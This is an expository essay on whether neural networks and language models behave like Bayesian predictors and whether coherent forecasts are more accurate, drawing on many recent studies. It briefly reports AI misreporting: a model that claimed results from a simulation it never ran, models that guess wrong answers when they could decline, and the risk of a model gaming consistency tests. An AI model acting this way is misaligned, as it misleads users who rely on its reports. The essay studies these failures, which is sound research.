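The general argument takes three lines. Let P(τ) be how often task τ comes up in training. The overall probability of a sequence x is then

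ξ(x) = Σ P(τ) × P(x | τ).

If the network gives whole sequences the probabilities π(x), its expected log penalty is

E[ −log π(x) ] = E[ −log ξ(x) ] + KL(ξ ‖ π).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, and the second is zero only if π equals ξ. Training that lowers the penalty therefore brings the network closer to ξ by the same amount. And ξ predicts the next observation by

ξ(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) × P(next | τ, past),

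which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) attaches two conditions to this result: the network must be capable of representing the Bayesian predictor, and training must reach the minimum. The second condition is harder to meet for predictions based on more data, because training then pushes the network less strongly toward the Bayesian answer. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a network that uses the observed frequency, 0.7, as its probability of heads has an expected loss only about 0.004 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. After a single head, the same network would give tails a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite one time in three.

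The hardness results of the last section also apply to trained networks. A network that quickly gave exact answers to every large problem could also solve the logic puzzles quickly, so any network must be slow or wrong on some problems.

### Networks trained for the purpose

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument on 14 kinds of problem for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. In ten of them, a network predicted random draws such as coin flips. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and had to balance playing the one that had paid better so far against learning more about the other. Each problem lasted 20 steps. The networks were tiny, with 32 units per layer for the predictions and 256 for the slot machines, but after training they behaved almost exactly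 like the ideal agent.

To predict a coin, an ideal agent needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the first network's internal state into the ideal agent's, and the translated states produced nearly the same predictions. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the first network also stores information an ideal agent can forget, such as whether the flips came heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads.

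The matching internal states are much weaker evidence than the matching behaviour, which appeared only after training. On the slot machines, the internal states of untrained networks often matched about as well as those of trained ones, probably because a large random network retains some information about all its past inputs.

Later work used transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues trained transformers on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The best-known product of this approach is TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing labels in tables, such as which patients in a hospital's records have a disease. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. Given a new table with some of the labels filled in, it predicts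 the rest in one pass, without further training. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the developers reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN's predictions after 2.8 seconds were better than those of a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

Bayesian neural networks need a prior over millions of weights, and nobody has good intuitions about weights. TabPFN avoids this difficulty because its developers expressed their prior by choosing what kinds of table to generate for training. Its success on real tables suggests that they chose well, but it can't show how close the network comes to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute.

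In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are small problems where the exact posterior has a formula and a network provably cannot succeed by memorizing. The transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact posterior, both when they had to eliminate hypotheses and when they had to track a hidden state. Networks of the same capacity but without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger. Log loss sets the same target for both kinds of network, so the difference must come from what each can represent or learn.

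### Testing general language models

Language models also train on log loss, which penalizes their prediction of each next word in an enormous collection of text. One can think of each document as a task whose unknowns are its topic, author and style. A model that infers the kind of document from the earlier text will predict the rest better. The same skill lets it learn a pattern from a few examples in a prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Genewein and colleagues expect models to get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs could each prevent a model from reaching it.

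Checking this is difficult because nobody can write down the distribution of internet text or calculate the ideal predictions for it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a test that needs neither. It uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. For such data, a Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property, which means that imagining more data doesn't change the prediction on average.

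The coin shows how this works. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the ideal agent gives the 11th flip a 2/3 probability of heads. If that flip is heads, its next prediction will be 9/13, and if it is tails, 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

so it gives the 12th flip the same probability as the 11th. If a model generates its own imaginary flips and its predictions drift in one direction as it reads them, it is treating its own inventions as news. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

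The experiments covered Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In the coin experiments, a model saw 50 flips and continued the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, violations were more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, nearly all the models clearly failed in the main experiment, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms. A second test measured uncertainty, which should shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

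The long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. As Falck and colleagues point out, small errors add up. A model that errs on 1% of steps will err at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step ones. The failures on the bell curve and the medical texts came in short continuations, so they are harder to attribute to accumulated small errors.

Falck and colleagues' test assumes a particular kind of prior, so it does not justify their conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Any program that gives a probability for each next symbol also gives one for every whole sequence, so its predictions always fit some joint distribution. The test detects whether that distribution treats the 51st flip differently from the 100th. An ideal agent would also treat them differently if it suspected that the list might drift or follow a pattern, as many lists of numbers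 on the internet do. But a model that does this would still give bad answers if someone used it to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial, where the order of the patients is irrelevant.

### What the inconsistency costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models change their predictions when the order of the examples in a prompt changes, and calculate how much this worsens their log score. They prove that the expected extra penalty for using one arbitrary order has two parts: the penalty that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all orders, and the penalty added by not averaging.

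Suppose the correct probability is 2/3, but a model assigns 0.60 when it sees the flips in one order and 0.73 when it sees them in another. The inconsistency is obvious, but it adds only about 0.014 bits to the expected log loss per prediction, and the average of the two probabilities is almost exactly right.

Chlon and colleagues measured how far the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, diverged from the ideal. After 256 examples, the divergence was 0.020 and 0.011 bits respectively with two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits with four. Averaging over different orders of the examples reduced the smaller model's divergence on two outcomes to about 0.002 bits, which is why the paper's title calls the models Bayesian "in expectation".

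These extra losses are small in absolute terms, but the smaller model's is about seven times what an ideal agent loses by not knowing the coin exactly, which is about 0.003 bits per flip after 256 flips. The models did worse on harder problems. After 100 examples, the smaller model was still 0.13 bits from the Bayesian answer when predicting a number from one other number, and 0.32 bits away when predicting from two.

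A close match after 256 examples is also weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, because by then the observed frequency gives almost the same answer. So Chlon and colleagues also tested short prompts. After a single example with four possible outcomes, the smaller model's order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency by 3.3 bits. This is good evidence, because the model keeps some probability for outcomes it hasn't seen, as a Bayesian would. The researchers also found a running count of outcomes inside the models. When they replaced the smaller model's count with the count from another prompt, its predictions changed to match.

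The sensitivity to order comes from the part of a transformer that encodes each word's position. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without this part made the same predictions for every order, up to rounding error. But language models need it because word order affects meaning. In a control task where the first example mattered more than the others, disrupting the position information raised the smaller Qwen model's average penalty from 0.12 to 0.66.

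### Stated beliefs

A model's next-word probabilities may be nearly Bayesian even if the probabilities it states are not. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen et al., 2026) tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other. The researchers ask a model for its prior over four hypotheses and for the probability of the evidence under each one. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior these answers imply, and measure how far the model's stated posterior is from it. This test doesn't require the model to have any particular prior, which avoids the main weakness of the martingale test.

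Filbry and colleagues used an external standard as well. They invented sciences with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave each model the full mathematical description, so that every posterior had a correct value. When they could reason at length, the best models came close to that value, and most of their remaining mistakes were slips in arithmetic. In a harder version without a formula for the posterior, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed a simulation, then reported results from one it had never run. Once it had access to Python, it wrote the simulation and got close to the right answer. (These experiments also measured how updating affects success at a task, and tested models with Dutch books.)

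A reasoning model that writes out Bayes' rule and applies it is following an explicit procedure, while the coin-predicting networks give Bayesian answers without one. Success with reasoning turned on is therefore little evidence about whether pretraining alone makes a model Bayesian.

### Training coherence and updating into a model

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to train a language model to make more consistent predictions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, they first asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently drawn answers in the prompt beforehand reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its own later ones reduced it much further.

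Steadier beliefs were not always better. On a set of everyday questions, the model was right 78% of the time when it answered once, but the beliefs it settled on after many answers were right only 50% of the time. Putting five independent answers in the prompt brought accuracy back to 78% but worsened calibration, raising the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.11 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.07. A model that just copies its earlier answers would also have stable beliefs, so stability alone is a poor goal for training.

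Qiu and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. Users differ in how much they care about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The researchers programmed a Bayesian assistant that starts out uncertain about these preferences and updates by Bayes' rule. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another copy on the flights users preferred.

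*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these models in detail. The table gives its results for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Trained on users' true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence of internal beliefs from the exact posterior | 0.45 | 0.35 |
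| Correct response to implanted beliefs (chance is about 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Agreement if a program decides using the model's internal beliefs | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Without fine-tuning, the model agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as random guessing would. The comparison in the first row is a little unfair, because only one of the fine-tuned models had the assistant as its teacher. The other rows are more informative. For these, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the model's beliefs about a user from its internal activity. They also implanted beliefs, such as that the user strongly prefers cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendations changed accordingly. The Bayes-trained model usually acted on the implanted belief, while the other largely ignored it.

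In the last row, the researchers had an ordinary program use the beliefs they had read out to choose the flight with the highest expected utility. This barely improved on the Bayes-trained model's own choices, so that model's remaining errors come mostly from imperfect beliefs. The other model's beliefs contained useful information that it didn't use when choosing.

Noise probably explains why training on the true answers works less well than training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. By the log-loss argument, a model that trains on enough true choices should also arrive at the Bayesian prediction, so both methods have nearly the same target. But in the first round, the assistant has no information about the user, so the flight the user wants is partly a matter of luck, and a model needs many examples to average the luck out. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only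 on what the assistant has seen, so it doesn't vary with that luck.

Even the Bayes-trained model doesn't seem to update one round at a time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted its attention so that information could only pass from each round to the next, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they let it combine the rounds only at the end, agreement fell to 0.68. Its normal method is probably more like combining the rounds at the end than updating after each one, but it isn't exactly either.

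Qiu and colleagues found that the benefits carried over to tasks outside the training, including hotel recommendations and shopping for real products on the web. All of these tasks involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave to future work whether their results hold for other kinds of inference.

### The prior is the training distribution

A network can learn to predict like an ideal agent whose prior matches the tasks the network trained on. Suppose half the coins in training land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the odds are 256 to 1 that the coin is of the second kind, so the ideal prediction for the next flip is a 0.80 chance of heads. A network trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, should predict 0.67 from the same flips. Each prediction is right for the coins that network trained on, so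 choosing between them requires knowing where the coin came from.

The approximation is less reliable outside the training distribution. Suppose a network trained only on coins that land heads between 40% and 60% of the time is given a sequence with 90 heads in 100 flips. Even an ideal agent with the same prior would predict heads with a probability of only about 0.59, and more flips could never take it above 0.6. The network may not match even that prediction, because a sequence like this comes up less than once in ten billion training sequences, so training has had practically no chance to correct its output.

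Prompting can't always adapt a trained network to a new task. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases and searched for six-symbol prefixes that would adapt them to new tasks. For a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prefix of ordinary flips helped, since one head and five tails should move the predicted probability of heads to 2/8. A prefix of artificial inputs that didn't correspond to any real flips made the predictions optimal. But when the new task was an equal mixture of 20% and 80% coins, no prefix was good enough, even with 25 symbols. Conditioning a flat prior on coin flips always produces a posterior with a single peak, and the mixture needs two. Retraining the networks' weights solved the problem.

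An unfamiliar situation may call for an agent to be cautious instead of acting on a confident best guess. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), meta-trained agents approach new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be, while people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents respond differently when they lack knowledge, and these changes worked in experiments on basic decision problems. The resulting agents are, by design, less Bayesian than those from ordinary meta-training.

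## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

If agents succeed to the extent that they approximate the Bayesian ideal, forecasters whose probabilities are more consistent with one another should also predict better. Language models are good subjects for testing this because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't use earlier answers to make later ones agree, and then compare the answers with the facts. More coherent models do tend to be more accurate. Whether making a forecaster more coherent also makes it more accurate depends on the method used.

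### Incoherence as a bookmaker's profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed language models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. Each model gave a probability for each of the 14 events that can be formed from these ranges, excluding the certain event and the impossible one.

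A model once gave a 40.00% chance to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The first two figures should add up to the third, but they come to only 78.33%. As in the earlier horse-race example, a bookmaker can trade $1 tickets on all three ranges and keep the difference of 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar of tickets, whatever the stock does.

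The measure of incoherence is the largest profit of this kind that the bookmaker can guarantee when the tickets he trades pay at most $1 in total:

profit = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ × (Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the size of the bet on it (negative if the bookmaker sells), and Eᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. One can calculate the profit without knowing which events happened. The profit also equals the smallest margin within which every forecast can be adjusted to make the set coherent. In the example, moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points is enough.

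Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a version in which the price rises as the bookmaker buys, in a way that matches the log score. For forecasts p of an event and q of its negation, his guaranteed profit is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. The second pair is worse on this measure because a small difference in probability near 0 or 1 is a large difference in odds.

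### More coherent models are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and all had known answers by September 2024. The researchers checked ten rules of probability and correlated the forecasters' violations with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

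| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B), given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B), given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations and comes from at most 14 forecasters, so luck probably raised it. The researchers calculated four correlations for each rule, using two measures of inconsistency on two sets of questions. The other three for this rule, and all four for a version with three events, are 0.69 or more, so the rule still seems informative. This is probably because it is hard to satisfy without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the negation rule but breaks the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

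Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 newer models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Part of the explanation is that daily stock returns are almost unpredictable. If they followed a bell curve, someone who ignored the history and gave each of the 14 events its bell-curve probability would have a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The Brier score also squares errors, so small incoherences add little to it. A profit of 0.02 means that no forecast has to move by more than two percentage points to reach coherence, so the avoidable Brier penalty is at most 0.0004 per question. With a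 profit of 0.2, it could be as much as 0.04. Incoherence can therefore worsen the scores of the least coherent models, but among the more coherent ones it is too small to explain any visible difference in accuracy.

So the two rankings probably match closely because a more capable model is likely to be better both at weighing evidence and at keeping its numbers consistent. In Paleka and colleagues' study, forecasters' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only a little below the correlations for all ten rules together. Memory could also contribute, because some of Andrews and Sarkar's models finished training after the dates in question, and a model that remembered a stock's return would be both accurate and coherent.

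Coherence can also change when a model's knowledge doesn't. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the request mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the person offered a gut feeling of "around 70%". When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one conversation, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. A news headline about the company gave the model more information but made its forecasts less coherent. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical when the researchers repeated the question five times.

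### Contradictions as a warning sign

Comparing answers from a single model removes differences in general ability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this for seven models. In one of the test's problems, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from its past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. Given the evidence in the prompt, the paper has a 25.8% probability of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The chance that it closes is therefore

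0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these quantities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the sum that its other answers implied. Scientist AI, a safety proposal, relies on this kind of averaging. Every problem had an exact correct answer, so the test could measure coherence and accuracy independently.

The average gap between the direct and implied answers was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (1.5 percentage points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1.9), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (6.1). Gaps were close to zero when the prompt stated every number, except in problems that chained several claims together. More reasoning didn't seem to improve coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when a change of wording led a model to reason longer about the same problem, its coherence didn't reliably change.

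For every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. As Potash points out, this is partly automatic. If two answers to the same question are 20 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more. If the two answers had independent errors drawn from the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the gap and the size of the direct answer's error would already be about 0.37. Haiku's 0.40 is barely above that, while GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.62 is well above it.

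A large gap is still a useful warning, and it can be measured without knowing the truth. For the five of seven models that had enough large gaps to judge, the direct answer's average error was about two to five times as large when the gap was large as when it was very small. But the gap doesn't show which answer is more accurate. On problems with a large gap, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all problems, it was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the implied one would have made these models coherent, but it would have made most of their answers worse.

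Not all contradictions have the same remedy. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gap mostly varied with the wording of the question, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained however Potash phrased the question.

### What projection guarantees

The simplest way to repair incoherent forecasts is projection, which replaces them with the nearest coherent set. By the theorem about accuracy discussed earlier, this is certain to reduce the total penalty. It isn't certain to improve the forecast that somebody cares about, as an example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, makes clear. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, since every win by 5% is also a win by 1%.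 Projection changes both forecasts to 45%, with these effects on the Brier penalties:

| Result | "At least 1%" | "At least 5%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.360 → 0.303 | 0.250 → 0.303 | 0.610 → 0.605 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% | 0.360 → 0.303 | 0.250 → 0.203 | 0.610 → 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.160 → 0.203 | 0.250 → 0.203 | 0.410 → 0.405 |

The total falls in every row, but in two of the three rows one forecast gets worse. Projection adjusts both forecasts by the same amount because it uses no information about which is better. If the 40% came from good polling and the 50% from a careless guess, projection worsens the good forecast while improving the bad one.

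For an event and its negation, the earlier argument from Pythagoras's theorem gives the exact improvement. Let a be the forecast of the event and q the forecast of its negation, which implies a forecast b = 1 − q for the event. Projection replaces a and b with their average, which reduces the pair's total penalty by (a − b)²/2. This helps someone who needs both forecasts, but someone who needs only the forecast of the event gains on average only if b is not much less accurate than a.

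Paleka and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a better forecaster. Their program took a question, generated related questions, got a probability for each from GPT-4o-mini, and adjusted the probabilities until they satisfied a chosen rule. It then kept only the adjusted probability for the original question. The table gives results for the news questions after four rounds of adjustment.

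| Rule enforced | Average inconsistency over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Negation, and same answer to a rephrased question | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Same answer to a rephrased question | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule reduced violations of that rule by about nine tenths, but violations of several others increased and the forecasts became less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method brings no reliable improvement in accuracy. The two versions with the lowest overall inconsistency also had the best Brier scores, which suggests that coherence may help. But these are variants of one small model, and both ask a question in several forms and combine the answers. This averages out some of the model's errors, which would improve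 accuracy even if coherence itself made no difference.

### Three routes to coherence

Yuan and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far, because they made the same forecasts more coherent in several different ways. The forecasts came from GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news from before each question's release. For each question from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, another model wrote related ones, such as its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, or a series of increasingly general events, making groups of about seven questions. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately, and the researchers then tried to reconcile the answers.

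The paper's own method was to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to revise each forecast after reading all the forecasts in the group and the reasoning behind them. Training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying near the original forecasts. The paper compared this method with projection, and with asking GPT-5.1 to revise the whole group to satisfy the rules without seeing the earlier reasoning. The Brier score was calculated only on the 1,587 original questions in the test.

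| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 1 | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Fine-tuned model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 with the rules, no access to the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
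| GPT-5.1 with the reasoning, one question at a time | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Accuracy did not improve in proportion to coherence. The two methods that removed every violation did not have the best Brier scores; one improved the forecasts slightly, and the other made them worse. In the two rows for GPT-5.1, the model became perfectly coherent but less accurate when it had the rules without the evidence. Its accuracy improved when it could read the evidence, with hardly any gain in coherence.

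The same pattern appears in the fine-tuned model. Removing the reward for consistency left its accuracy about the same (the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance). Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement but left the model almost as coherent. So accuracy improved mainly because the model reread the evidence and learned from past outcomes. Comparing related questions may have contributed less than one would expect, since a version that read ten independent answers to the same question, and no related questions, still improved the Brier score by 8.9%.

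Projection's modest result also fits the arithmetic above. GPT-5.1's forecasts were worse for the negated questions than for the originals, with Brier scores of 0.176 and 0.152, but projection gives both equal weight. Fine-tuning improved the negated forecasts by 20%, about twice as much as it improved the originals.

Accuracy can also lead to coherence. Training without a reward for consistency still removed about half of the violations in the fine-tuned model. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result by Chandak and colleagues, who found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced how much a bookmaker could exploit it. The truth is coherent, so forecasts that get close enough to it can't contradict each other much. But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, as the earlier examples show.

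Coherence is still useful. Yuan and colleagues argue that people use forecasts to make decisions, and that it is hard to act on two forecasts that contradict each other. Even plain projection helps somebody who will use the whole group of forecasts, because it is guaranteed to improve the total Brier score. The experiments are evidence against a stronger claim, that one can improve a particular forecast by any desired amount just by making it agree with related forecasts.

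### Adjusting and weighting human experts

Researchers had been repairing human forecasts in this way long before language models could make any. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed combining a panel's forecasts by finding the coherent set closest to all of them. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, illustrate why a plain average isn't enough with three imaginary judges and two events:

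| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chris | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average without Chris | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Chris thinks B is impossible but gives "A and B" a probability of 0.60. Because of him, the average forecast makes "A and B" more likely than B alone. Switching to the nearest coherent set of probabilities removes the contradiction, but Chris's forecast still raises the estimate for "A and B". It would probably be more sensible to give his forecasts less weight.

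Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts is NP-hard in general, as exact inference is, so it can be impractical for panels that assess thousands of events. Predd and colleagues instead divide the forecasts into small groups of related events and repeatedly repair each group in turn. No repair can move the forecasts as a whole further from any coherent set. The actual outcomes, written as 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one, form a coherent set, so no repair can increase the total Brier penalty. However, the final forecasts are only guaranteed to be coherent within each group. Osherson and Vardi had already found that moving real panels' forecasts to the nearest coherent set made the forecasts more accurate.

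Later studies gave less weight to people like Chris when combining forecasts. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events in the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to coherent people improved the combined forecasts. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people a few additional related questions about each event. They used the answers to adjust each person's forecasts and set that person's weight, and reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

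Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent needs a different justification from giving more weight to coherent forecasters. For adjustment, the theorem guarantees only that the total penalty will fall, perhaps by very little. Weighting requires only that coherence correlate with accuracy. If people who know more about an election, or who take more care, also contradict themselves less, their coherence is a good reason to listen to them, even if becoming more coherent wouldn't have improved anyone's forecasts. The language-model results also support weighting. Someone who has to choose among forecasters before any outcomes are known can learn something from their contradictions, as long as the forecasters aren't trying to do well on a consistency test. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to score well on such tests without predicting any better.

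### Knowing when not to answer

Coherence checks don't test the ability to recognize when one doesn't know something, which matters a great deal to users. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its credence that the answer is correct is above 50%. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right.

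Leading models differ widely on this measure. In tests by Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rate in a recent Artificial Analysis ranking was 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A different model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered the most questions correctly (79%). Opus 5.5 was also among the two most coherent models in Potash's study, though at a lower effort setting, so coherence evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing.

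A model can reach a rate of zero by declining every question, just as a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by always saying 50%. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

A high rate doesn't prove that a model's credences are wrong, either. A model might correctly put the chance that its answer is right at 20% and give the answer anyway, because its training never penalized wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it blamed other benchmarks for encouraging such guesses by awarding points for correct answers and deducting none for mistakes. Guessing has a large effect on the score. If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but the first answers 4% of the rest wrongly and the second 59%, their net scores on a scale from −100 to 100 are about 58 and 36.

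## How much error in its beliefs an agent can afford

A model should answer a question on AA-Omniscience if its credence in its answer is above 50%, so an error that leaves the credence on the same side of 50% doesn't change its score. Other decisions are similar. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and nothing otherwise. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6 and the agent thinks it is 0.9, it still gives the best answer, so the error of 0.30 doesn't lower its expected score. If the probability is 0.45 and the agent thinks it is 0.55, it answers "yes" when "no" would be better. This error is only a third as large, but it lowers the expected score from 0.55 to 0.45.

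### The most that one decision can lose

Although the cost of an error varies, it has an upper limit. Let q be the right probabilities and p the agent's. The total variation distance between them is

e = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is also the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Switching from q to p moves a total probability of e from some outcomes to others, and no outcome is worth more than 1 or less than 0, so the expected utility of any action changes by at most e. Let a\* be the best action according to q, and let a be the one the agent chooses because it looks best according to p. Then

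EU_q(a\*) ≤ EU_p(a\*) + e ≤ EU_p(a) + e ≤ EU_q(a) + 2e.

The middle step holds because the agent prefers a to a\*. A single decision therefore loses at most 2e, and the loss can come very close to this limit. For example, if the probability of "yes" is 0.40 and the agent puts it just above 0.50, the agent answers "yes" and its expected score is 0.40, when answering "no" would have given it 0.60.

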